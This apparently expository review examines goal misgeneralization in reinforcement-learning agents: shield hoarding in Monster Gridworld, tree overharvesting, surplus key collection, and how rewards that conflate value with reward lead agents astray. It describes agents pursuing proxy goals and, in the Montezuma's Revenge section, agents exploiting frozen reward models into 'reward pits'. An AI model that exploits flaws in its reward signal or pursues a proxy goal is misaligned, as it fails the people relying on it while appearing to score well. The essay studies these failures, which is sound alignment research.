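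An agent in the middle might also have a simple goal and pursue it badly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a measure that allows for this. For each score an agent could reach on a given goal, the method takes the most random policy that reaches that score. It then checks how well the best-fitting of these policies predicts the agent's actions. This could distinguish a clumsy apple collector from a skilled collector of apples and shields, even if their totals were similar, because the clumsy one would make mistakes in every direction while the skilled one would head straight for shields. The videos and the random agent's curve suggest that the 25-step agent was heading for shields on purpose, in the sense that it reached them more often than it would have by chance.

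Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even a good measure would settle which goal an agent has. They ask how anyone could tell a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a slightly more detailed version of it. In their example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The same problem arises with the shield agent, because "collect apples and shields", "collect shields until you hold ten, then apples" and "collect whatever is nearest" may all fit the same curve. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

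This seems too pessimistic for a board with 196 cells, where a researcher can set up almost any choice and watch what the agent does, but it does apply to the published curves. They show that the agent collected shields it couldn't use, but they are too coarse to show which goal, if any, it was following. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to define a proxy goal for their own keys game, so they reported the average number of keys the agent carried and treated more than three as a sign that it overvalued keys. The equivalent here would be the number of shields the agent holds after the last monster has gone.

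### How the designers got the effect

In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah answered from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. Shah said that for Monster Gridworld, the team knew from the beginning that they wanted an agent that needed shields in short training episodes and kept collecting them in longer ones, because shields had mattered so much more in training. They then had to "play around with the setup quite a bit" to get relatively clean results.

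Shah gave two examples of what went wrong. At first, the agent learned to escape the monsters by running around the board instead of collecting shields. The team fixed this by giving the monsters a 20 per cent chance of a double move, which made them faster than the agent. In the other example, the agent never learned to plan its path well and seemed to move almost at random. Shah thought that the apples and shields might have been so densely packed that planning hardly helped, and that the team had probably either removed some of them or enlarged the board.

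Both changes affected how the agent played while monsters were still present. The first made shields nearly indispensable, and the second made it worthwhile to walk straight to them. Neither added a reward for shields or hid the monsters from view, so the agent's failure to switch still came from its training. The effect may depend on how much the agent needs shields. When running away worked, the agent had no use for shields and didn't develop a habit of collecting them. It overvalued them only in a version of the game where it could hardly do without them.

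The team abandoned other attempts. They thought a language model used to summarising news might learn that stating facts is important, and then invent facts when it summarised essays that contained few. Shah recalled that the model sometimes made things up, but the overall impression was "it does weird stuff", with no clear goal behind it. The team also tried a version of Monster Gridworld in which learning never stops. The agent typically failed to learn even to collect shields, so they removed the shields, and that version became the experiment with trees.

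### What a designed demonstration can show

A designer who keeps adjusting a game until an agent fails can still learn from the failure. The three kinds of agent played the same game and differed only in the length of their training episodes, so comparing them gives good evidence that short episodes caused the surplus shields, whatever exactly the agent learned from them. The comparison also answers an objection from a commenter under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, who called the examples failures of capability because the agent's environment suddenly changes and it has no chance to learn from the change, "so of course it fails". The 100-step agent did well in the test even though it had no chance to learn during it either.

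The commenter still has a point. The 25-step agent could find apples, find shields and deal with monsters, but perhaps it had never learned to notice that the monsters were gone and change its behavior. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether that is a missing skill or a wrong goal depends on how quickly more training would correct it. They don't report that test for this agent.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how often such things happen. If a team keeps changing a game until an effect appears and publishes only that version, every published case will show the effect. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and that these give little information about how likely it is. When they announced the paper, they asked other researchers to study that likelihood. One study they suggested would list features that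 stay fixed throughout training, change them one at a time, and count what share of the changes leads to a misgeneralized goal. In Monster Gridworld, the presence of monsters is one such feature, or nearly one. The size of the board and the supply of apples are others, and the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do if those changed.

The same forum thread contains a rough guess at the answer. One reader concluded from the examples that agents can misgeneralize competently in odd circumstances, but that they don't do so by default in most situations. Shah agreed that this was true of the systems of the time, which he thought weren't very general or competent, but he didn't expect it to hold for more capable ones. A gridworld agent built to fail provides little evidence for or against that forecast.

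*Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, asks researchers to say whether each main claim rests on behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic evidence, and to avoid the language of intent unless they have the last kind. It also asks them to look for an established phenomenon in machine learning that would explain the same behaviour. The evidence from Monster Gridworld is behavioural, so by this standard it does not justify describing the agent in terms of intent. One possible ordinary explanation is that the network may have learned a strong tendency to collect shields, which was right on nearly every training board, and a weaker adjustment for the number of monsters, which few of those boards required.

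## The agent that cuts down its own supply of trees

Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld agent plays one endless game and gets a reward for every tree it cuts down. Unlike the shield agent, which had stopped learning by the time they gave it longer episodes, it keeps adjusting its policy as it plays. It still loses nearly all its reward for a long time, because it becomes good at cutting down trees before it learns to leave enough standing for new ones to grow.

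The game grew out of the never-ending version of the shield game, in which agents failed to learn. Rohin Shah told Kaufmann that the game needed only a little tuning once the team had removed the shields, and Shah thought it still showed a similar issue. But without shields, the agent had no useless object to hoard, so the game shows a slightly different mistake from the one the team set out to produce.

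### How the trees grow back

The board is 10 by 10 cells and starts with ten trees, the most it can hold. Cutting down a tree earns a reward of 1. The agent sees the whole board, so it can tell how many trees are standing, but the board doesn't show how fast new ones appear.

Whenever fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one may appear in a random empty cell. The probability of this at each step is

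r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The fraction grows with the number of trees, so a well-stocked board regrows faster than a sparse one. The "max" stops the probability from falling below r_min, which makes a difference only when there are no trees left.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step | Average wait, in steps | Drop in that chance if the agent fells one more |
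| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 5.0 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 7.3 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | – |

In the long run the agent can't cut down trees faster than they appear, so it can take at most about 290 trees per thousand steps, and only if it keeps the board close to full. If it lets the number of trees settle at seven, it gets about a tenth fewer. If it always left one tree standing, it would get about 87 per thousand steps.

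The tree supply recovers easily from overcutting as long as one tree survives. If the agent stops cutting at that point, the supply grows from one tree to ten in about 49 steps on average. Once the last tree is gone, a new one takes an average of a million steps to appear.

Even so, felling the last tree can be the right choice if the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough. If one tree is left and we ignore walking time, felling it earns 1 immediately. Leaving it and felling only the new trees that appear earns 0.087 per step on average, for a discounted total of about 0.87 if γ = 0.9 and about 8.7 if γ = 0.99. The agent in the experiment eventually learned to leave trees standing, so its discounting was presumably mild enough to make that worthwhile.

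An empty board is so harmful to the tree agent because no automatic reset restocks it. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) points out that such resets make learning easier because they remove states from which an agent can't recover. Its examples are simulated walking robots, which have trouble getting up after a fall or can't get up at all. If the environment puts a fallen robot back on its feet, the robot can spend its training learning to walk.

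Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the board at once, all with the same policy, which they synchronised every 128 steps. A single empty board takes about a million steps to grow a tree, but when all 256 are empty, the learner still gets a tree on one of them about every 3,900 steps.

### From clumsy felling to an empty board

Shah and colleagues tracked what the agent learned by measuring its "affinity" for trees, meaning how strongly its policy goes for trees when a given number are standing. They calculated this from 200-step test runs. A count of felled trees would not measure affinity, because it also depends on how many trees there are to fell. Affinity is lower on sparse boards if the agent holds back when trees are scarce, and constant if it goes for trees just as readily however many are standing.

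At first the agent moves more or less at random and cuts down the trees it bumps into. Ten trees take up a tenth of the board, so an agent that stepped into random cells would hit one on at most about one step in ten. Trees can grow back almost three times as fast as that, so the board keeps nearly all ten trees.

The agent then learns to walk straight to the trees. Each gain in speed brings more reward and at first does no harm, because trees can regrow faster than the agent cuts them. But on a board with nine trees, the nearest is usually only two or three steps away. Once the agent walks there directly, it can fell a tree every two or three steps, while a new one appears every three or four at best. Its affinity for trees stays about the same however many are left.

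So the trees run out. Reward then stays close to zero for a long time, well below what the agent earned when it was untrained and bumped into trees at random.

Learning is slow in this phase because, while the boards are empty, nearly all the agent's new experience is of walking around with nothing to fell. It can't make up for this with older experience. According to *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), Shah and colleagues trained it with a method based on V-MPO, which is "on-policy": it learns from what the current policy is doing and doesn't reuse old records. When a tree appears, it is about six or seven steps away on average, and there is a roughly 45 per cent chance that a second tree appears before the agent gets there. The agent therefore sometimes gets two or three trees before the board is empty again, and these short runs are almost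 its only evidence that trees come from other trees.

The agent eventually learns to hold back. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* uses the published affinity curves to describe the final policy as felling trees only when more than six are standing, and gives seven or eight as the best number to keep. The formula also supports this range. A higher stock would regrow only slightly faster, and the agent needs a little slack for the time it spends walking.

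The forum post also takes the 256 boards as a sign that the result is reproducible, but the boards aren't independent, because one policy controls all of them. If that policy becomes greedy, it becomes greedy on every board, so the 256 boards amount to a single training run. Better evidence is that Shah and colleagues picked the published run at random and say that their runs with other random seeds looked the same. They don't report how much the length of the collapse varied between runs, though that length affects how to classify it.

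Nobody released code for the environment. *Reproducing the tree gridworld*, a project write-up from a course on AI alignment, describes a version rebuilt from the published rules, with hand-drawn graphics. When the write-up was written, an agent had learned to fell trees after about 100,000 steps, but the long training run that would show whether the forest collapses had not yet been attempted.

Recovery also depends on r_min, the chance that a new tree appears on an empty board, which the designers set to one in a million. If r_min were 0, a board that lost its last tree would stay empty forever, and Shah and colleagues note that the agent would then never recover, because it would have no more reward to learn from. The agent would make the same mistake in both versions, but it can learn from that mistake only if new trees can still appear.

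### Worth more standing than felled

The agents took more keys and shields than they could use, although these earned no reward themselves. Felling a tree does earn reward, so the tree-chopping agent should fell as many as possible over the whole game. In their table of examples, Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as chopping trees sustainably and the misgeneralized goal as chopping them as fast as possible.

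The agent overvalues speed, which is a means to its reward. While the agent was clumsy, learning to fell trees faster was worthwhile because it was felling far fewer than could grow back. Above about 0.29 trees per step, extra speed only makes the tree supply collapse sooner. A faster agent then gets some of its reward earlier but much less in total.

As part of the same mistake, the agent undervalues standing trees, which are also a means to reward because they make new trees more likely. It behaves as though every tree were worth only the one point it gets for felling it. This hardly matters on a nearly full board. Cutting from nine trees to eight gains one tree now and loses 0.013 trees per step for as long as the stock stays lower, so the loss takes about 76 steps to catch up with the gain. When the agent cuts from two trees to one, the loss catches up in only about 20 steps. The last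 tree is the most valuable, because without it the agent gets almost nothing for a million steps.

In terms of reward and value, the tree agent does nearly the reverse of what the keys agent did. The keys agent treated keys as though they still led to reward when they no longer did. The tree agent pursues immediate reward and neglects the value of the trees it destroys. An agent that had conflated reward and value, and so treated standing trees as rewarding in themselves, would have been reluctant to cut them down. The tree experiment is therefore poor evidence that agents come to value useful objects as ends, although it may still show that a habit such as felling trees quickly can persist after it stops being useful.

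The cause of the shift is also different. Koch and colleagues changed the numbers of keys and chests, and Shah and colleagues made the shield episodes longer. In the Tree Gridworld, the agent caused the shift itself. As it got better at cutting down trees, it emptied a full board and ended up in a situation that its training hadn't prepared it for.

### A wrong goal, or not knowing how trees grow

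An agent that wanted to harvest as many trees as possible in the long run, but did not know that new trees depend on existing ones, would also cut them down as fast as it could. On this reading, the agent has the right goal and its ignorance causes the collapse, so it is wrong to call the failure goal misgeneralization.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward for each outcome. If the agent fails through incompetence, improving the first model would probably help. But if the second model is biased, improving the first could make things worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing more skilfully.

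The regrowth formula is a fact about how the environment works. If someone could give the greedy agent a correct model of it, the agent would start sparing trees at once if it aimed for the largest total, but would carry on as before if it aimed for speed. The tree agent probably has no separate model to replace, since V-MPO trains a policy directly and Ngo and colleagues offer their planning agent mainly as an aid to intuition. Still, the hypothetical shows what it would mean for the agent to be ignorant of regrowth, and nothing in the published run rules that out.

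The forum commenter who had called the examples failures of capability made a simpler point about the trees in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* The agent can keep learning and eventually does what its designers wanted. A simple learner like this "has to screw up once to learn from its mistakes", and the commenter found it rather impressive that the agent made only one. If this is right, the collapse is an early stage of training, and people wouldn't normally say that a half-trained agent has the wrong goal.

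Shah and colleagues' framework allows for continued learning. They count everything the agent has experienced up to a given step as its training and whatever it meets next as the test, even if the agent later learns from that test. By the time the agent has become skilled, its training consists mostly of boards with plenty of trees, where felling quickly and felling sustainably call for the same behaviour. The first sparse boards are then a new situation, in which the agent still fells trees skilfully but too quickly for the supply to last.

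This explanation seems right, though incomplete. An agent that acts while it learns can act only on what it has learned so far, and the version with r_min = 0 shows why learning more later may not help. The explanation also accounts for how an agent with a correct reward and endless training can still ruin its chances of future reward.

It doesn't address ignorance, however. The agent can't learn from full boards whether to prefer speed or sustainability, or, for the same reason, whether regrowth depends on the standing trees. A wrong goal and a wrong belief both fit everything the agent has seen, and both lead it to fell the last tree. Its later recovery doesn't show which was responsible, because the agent may have changed its goal, or it may have wanted the largest total throughout and finally learned how to get it.

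The agent may not have been completely ignorant that trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Before it emptied the board, it passed through boards with four, three and two trees, where new ones were already appearing more slowly, and it kept felling. But when trees appear at random, a wait of four steps is hard to tell from a wait of seven, and the agent had been rewarded for speed during most of its training. It could easily have run out of trees before it had seen enough sparse boards to learn from them.

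The tree agent also may not meet Shah and colleagues' own definition, which requires that someone could quickly tune the model to do the intended task well. The agent took a long time to recover. They describe the capability in this case as "chopping trees at a given speed", which the greedy agent may well have had. But felling sustainably also requires choosing the speed according to the number of trees left, and the agent had never had to do that.

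The long recovery doesn't prove that the agent lacked the capability. "Quickly" refers to how much training the network needs, and the agent had almost nothing to learn from during most of the collapse. A network that could learn restraint from a few thousand encounters with sparse boards would still take a very long time if it got one such encounter every 3,900 steps. A fair comparison would train both the greedy agent from just before the collapse and an untrained network on regularly restocked boards, and see whether the greedy agent learns to hold back much sooner.

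An earlier DeepMind experiment suggests that restocking matters a lot. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area completely, nothing regrows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. A single agent playing alone learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, and its returns improved steadily without collapsing. Every episode began with a fresh supply of apples, so overharvesting in one episode couldn't reduce the supply in the next. The comparison with the tree agent is loose, because the learning algorithm and the map were different and the apple agent saw only part of the map. Still, the result fits the idea that the tree agent's long failure had as much to do with the lack of resets as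 with what it was pursuing.

When several agents shared the apples, the results were much closer to those with the trees. The agents began by wandering about and picking up what they came across, then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the supply in every episode. Perolat and colleagues call these stages "naïvety" and "tragedy". At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They later recovered, but in a different way from the tree agent. They could knock one another out of the game for 25 steps, and they learned to do this more and more, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Without that option, the policies they learned were much less sustainable. An agent doesn't benefit from holding back when others take whatever it leaves, so competition is enough to explain the overharvesting, even if the agents had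 the right goal and understood how apples grow. This explanation doesn't apply to the tree agent, which had no competitors.

Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said in an interview quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) that it can be hard to tell a misgeneralized goal from a misgeneralized capability. The two are especially hard to tell apart in the tree agent's case. The keys agent could see that there were more keys than chests, and the shield agent could see that the monsters were gone, but neither acted on what it saw. The tree agent could see how many trees were left, but it could learn how that number affected its future only by letting the forest shrink.

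## How training can make a means look valuable in itself

The agent that gathers surplus keys never received a reward for picking one up. It learned to seek keys because training passes credit for an opened chest back to the steps that made it possible. Any agent learns to fetch the keys it needs this way, but the training levels gave this agent no chance to learn when to stop collecting them.

### How credit reaches the key

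An untrained agent in the corridor with one key and one chest wanders about. Now and then it happens to step onto the key and, some time later, onto the chest, and only that last step earns a reward. The critic, the part of the network that estimates value, starts with estimates near zero, so it hasn't predicted the reward. The error in its prediction at each step is

δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)

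where r is the reward for the step and V is the critic's estimate before and after it. When the agent opens the chest for the first time, δ is close to 1. Training then makes that last step more likely and raises the critic's estimate for standing next to the chest with a key.

After that, a step can earn credit without earning reward. Walking up to the chest with a key now takes the agent from a low estimate to a higher one, so δ is positive there too. Over many episodes the higher estimates spread back, step by step, to the moment when the agent picks up the key. Suppose that by then the critic's estimate is 0.6 just after the pickup and 0.2 just before it. Picking up the key earns no reward, but with γ = 0.9,

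δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34

and training makes the step onto the key more likely. Later the critic's estimates come to include the pickup in advance, δ at that step falls towards zero, and the credit moves on to the steps that lead to the key.

PPO, the training method behind the keys agent, also gives each action a share of the prediction errors on later steps, so picking up a key can get some credit directly from a chest opened later. With the settings that Langosco and colleagues list, this share shrinks by about 5 per cent with each step. An error 20 steps later counts for about 35 per cent, and one 50 steps later for about 7 per cent. If the next chest is dozens of steps away, most of the credit for picking up a key has to come through the critic's estimate of what a key is worth.

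### A weight that training never corrects

A deliberately crude critic can show how that estimate goes wrong. Suppose it predicts the number of chests the agent will still open as

aN + bS

where N is the number of unspent keys, in the maze or in the agent's possession, and S is the number of surplus keys, meaning those beyond the number of closed chests. If we ignore delay, the right weights are a = 1 and b = −1. Each key then adds one chest to the prediction, and each surplus key takes that chest away again.

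Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. In levels with twice as many chests as keys, S is always 0, so b never changes, while a settles at 1 and every prediction is correct. If b started near 0, this critic would predict eight opened chests in a test level with eight keys and four chests, and it would assign as much value to the eighth key as to the first.

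A real network has no ready-made input for surplus keys. Changing a weight to improve one prediction also changes the network's response to many other situations, so it might end up handling surplus keys well or badly by accident. No reward during training depended on how it handled them.

An occasional corrective level in training may not be enough. The 25-step shield agent probably met a few boards without monsters in training, yet it only partly switched to apples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a proxy goal can survive training that only approximately maximises expected reward, because rare levels hardly affect the average.

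### Why the agent might settle on keys

Many policies would have earned nearly full reward in the training levels, so it isn't obvious why training should produce one that overvalues keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, as otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal during training and diverge from it later. They regard both as weak requirements that almost any real task meets, and neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy.

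They think the most important factor is the inductive bias of the network and training method, meaning a tendency to favor some solutions over others. They expect a learned proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because it is denser, so the agent gets feedback on it more often.

Keys look like a good candidate because pursuing them is simple. A network only has to recognise a key to head for it, but to stop at the right number, it has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that are still closed. A bias towards some features over others can strongly affect what an agent pursues. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had been equally good guides to the reward, yet the agent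 went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Something other than correlation with the reward must have caused this preference, though the experiment doesn't show that the agent followed colour because it was simpler.

The case for density is weaker. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this goal is "less sparse" than opening chests. That is plausible early in training, when an agent that finds a key in half its episodes and opens a chest in half of those has twice as many episodes with a key as with a chest. But a competent agent in the training levels opens about one chest for every key it picks up, so the two events become almost equally common. The agent also got no reward for keys, so the extra pickups could help it learn only through the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues didn't test the idea by varying how common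 keys were during training, and they leave to future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

### When a proxy reward earns more of the real thing

Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 result for the idea of denser proxies. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited experience or a poor model of its surroundings can do better on the true measure of success by training on a different reward.

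In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. Singh and colleagues measured success by the amount of food eaten. They trained agents with each of 54,000 reward functions to see which led to the most eating.

The best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Where food was available throughout the agent's life, it gave 0.7 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the state of the boxes, and 0.2 or 0.1 for having just opened a box while hungry. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best reward for eating alone mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The bonus for opening boxes could also do harm. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more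 of the time but not take the time to eat, which is much the same mistake as gathering keys and leaving chests closed.

The gain was far larger in a second experiment, where a worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors. The agent could detect the worm only when standing on it, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

| What the agent got reward for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
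| --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and much more for doing things it hadn't done recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it planned with a model that wrongly predicted food where the agent had found food before. Adding a bonus for novelty made the agent keep searching.

These proxies helped because the agents had limitations. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a suitable way of learning could reach the best policy with a reward only for eating. The keys agent trained for 200 million steps in a fairly simple game, so it should have needed a proxy less. Singh and colleagues also chose their agents' reward functions, whereas nobody gave the keys agent a reward for keys. Their result explains why a search over reward functions would often favour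 rewarding a means. PPO searches over policies instead, so the result supports the explanation for surplus keys only by analogy.

### How far the comparison with appetite goes

Human evolution favours reproductive success, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Langosco and colleagues use this example to illustrate how proxies arise. Craving calories when food is plentiful looks a lot like an agent gathering surplus keys.

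The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, give a good reason for evolution to reward the means. They argue that a being that understood the world perfectly would do best if it cared only about the expected number of its descendants, but that one without such understanding does better if it also cares about intermediate steps such as eating.

Over generations, evolution determines what an animal finds rewarding from birth. During its life, the animal learns which situations lead to those rewards. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated both processes in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their agents had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more offspring. Each agent inherited its parent's reward function with random changes, then learned by reinforcement throughout its life. The population evolved positive rewards for food.

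Appetite is therefore a built-in reward, while the agent's attraction to keys is learned. Singh and colleagues describe how psychologists have found that these two kinds of reward differ in animals. A neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food can become rewarding itself, but it stops being rewarding unless food keeps following it. The opportunity to explore, which seems to be rewarding from birth, stays rewarding without any such pairing.

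If the value an agent places on keys is of the learned kind, an agent that keeps learning in levels full of surplus keys should gradually lose interest in them. The keys agent had no chance to, because its training ended before the test. The tree agent kept learning and eventually stopped felling every tree in reach. A person's taste for sugar, by contrast, can outlast decades of plenty, because learning during a lifetime doesn't replace what evolution built in.

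Food also appeals less to an animal that has just eaten. Even if food was generally scarce, our ancestors must sometimes have had full stomachs, so evolution could adjust the appeal of food to how much a person had already eaten. The keys agent developed no such limit because, in training, it never had more keys than it could use.

### A small reward for the means can do great harm

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when an agent's reward function itself rewards the means. A stand-in reward conflates reward and value if it equals (1 − β)r + βV, up to scaling and an added constant. Here r is the reward and V is the value of a state under the best policy, measured as the undiscounted total by which future rewards exceed their long-run average. When β is 0.1, the mixture is nine parts reward to one part value.

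Their example has only three states:

- In the common state the agent earns 0. It can stay there or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the means it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the end, which always succeeds.
- At the end it earns a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/20. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 20 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 per round, and a round averages 22 steps, so it earns about 0.86 per step, the most any policy can earn.

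If the stand-in reward is 1 at the means instead of −1 and is otherwise correct, a full round earns 21, or about 0.95 per step. Staying at the means earns more, 1 per step, so an agent that maximises the stand-in reward stays there forever. Its true reward falls from 0.86 per step to −1, the worst possible result.

The stand-in reward is still 20 times as large for the end as for the means, and corresponds to a β of only about 0.11. Such a small share is enough because the means is one certain step from the end and is therefore almost as valuable. Its value exceeds that of the common state by about 17.3, compared with 19.1 for the end. Eleven per cent of 17.3 is about 1.9, which turns a loss of roughly 0.9 into a gain of 1.

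The change is also abrupt. At a β of 0.10 the best policy for the stand-in reward is still to move on, and the agent loses nothing. It switches to staying at about 0.107. As the end becomes more rewarding and harder to reach again, the switch comes sooner:

| Reward at the end (M) | Chance of leaving the common state (ε) | Best true reward per step | β above which the agent stays at the means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
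| 20 | 1/20 | 0.86 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Marklund and colleagues prove this in general. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best for the stand-in reward earns a true reward of −1 per step.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar harm in more complex environments where the agent can't often return to high-reward states, and can often return to some state that has high value but earns well below the average reward.

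### Stuck at the top of a ladder

Marklund and colleagues' best real example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. A separate network, the reward model, learned from comparisons between short clips of play, and the agents trained on its output. Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agents did much worse, with the reward model's output rising while the real score collapsed.

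Marklund and colleagues describe a game in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues trace such rewards to how people choose between clips. A person may prefer the clip that ends just before success, even if neither shows success. A method that assumes people judge only what happens within each clip will then assign reward to the moment before success. The researchers prove that in the extreme case, where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the value function instead of the reward.

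But this probably isn't what happened on the ladder, because in most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments a program made the comparisons using the game's score, and the frozen reward models seem to have come from those runs. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. The reward model matched the score only roughly over short stretches of play, and an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. The effect is similar, because the agent is rewarded when it is about to succeed.

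Human judges caused the kind of trouble Marklund and colleagues describe. To encourage the agent, they preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The agent kept exploiting the reward model only when that model was frozen. If the comparisons continued during training, the judges could mark the new behaviour as bad, and the reward model learned to stop rewarding it.

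### Why keys and shields did less damage

The theorem concerns an agent that optimises a wrong reward function. The gridworld agents had a correct one, so the theorem doesn't explain their behaviour or predict how badly they would do. Marklund and colleagues treat the two problems separately in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

PPO also gives credit for changes in value, so passing credit back from chests to keys doesn't reward an agent for staying in a valuable state. In the corridor, standing next to the chest with a key has a value of 1. Waiting there gives δ = 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so training makes waiting less likely. If the agent instead received the state's value as a reward at every step, waiting there forever would be worth 10 at γ = 0.9, far more than opening the chest.

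Marklund and colleagues recount an older experiment in which an agent steering a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it. If the agent had lost as much reward for moving away as it got for moving closer, circling would have gained it nothing.

The two conditions still help us judge how much harm an agent could do if it treated keys or shields as rewarding in themselves. Chests meet the first condition, because each one pays only once. Keys don't meet the second if the agent is drawn to picking them up. A key disappears from the maze when the agent takes it, so the agent soon runs out of them and has lost only some time. An agent drawn to holding keys would be much worse, because it could keep them forever and would have to avoid chests, which use them up. The trained agent did open chests, so it doesn't fit this description.

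Monster Gridworld doesn't meet the first condition, because there are always more apples to collect. Shields come closer to meeting the second, because they earn no reward and the agent can keep collecting them after the monsters are gone. But Shah and colleagues let it hold no more than ten.

The inventory display that sometimes distracted the keys agent is the nearest thing to the ladder in these experiments. Unlike a key in the maze, a picture of a key doesn't disappear when the agent goes after it, so the agent could keep trying until time ran out.

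## How more varied training changes the behaviour

If the keys agent took surplus keys because its training levels had none, adding levels with surplus keys should prevent the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training new agents on many mixtures of levels. They also compared ordinary training with methods that search for the levels where an agent falls furthest short.

### The rebuilt keys game

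The agent is a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 cells, about a quarter of them walls. An ordinary level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a distinguishing (key-rich) level has 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind, so a lower limit on chests can't explain a lower return in key-rich levels, as it might in Langosco and colleagues' graph. Key-rich levels may still be a little harder, because their three chests are usually further away than the nearest three of ten. The return of agents trained only on key-rich levels shows roughly what is possible there.

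The mouse's input shows the keys it holds and the keys in the maze in separate layers, so the mouse is less likely to chase pictures of keys.

Sorting the levels required a proxy goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. If η = 0.25, a key is worth three times as much as a chest. If η = 1, only chests count, which is the intended goal. They never trained an agent on this proxy reward.

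The sorting is only approximate. Even a perfect agent sometimes walks past a chest to fetch a second key, because taking two neighbouring keys together can save a long trip later. A key-rich level might also have all its keys on the shortest route between the chests, so collecting them adds no steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore classify levels by the numbers of keys and chests and ignore the layout.

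### Highest average or smallest worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximise average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative called minimax regret training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible expected return minus the agent's own expected return, and this training aims to minimise the agent's largest regret across all possible levels.

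Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, and training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average return. A policy that plays ordinary levels perfectly but earns nothing in distinguishing levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes. But its worst-case regret could be as high as 1, so it would fail a test that allowed a worst-case regret of at most 0.02.

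The first of their two theorems shows that the weakness of averages is general. If the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy can pass training while pursuing the proxy goal perfectly in every level, at the expense of the intended goal. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

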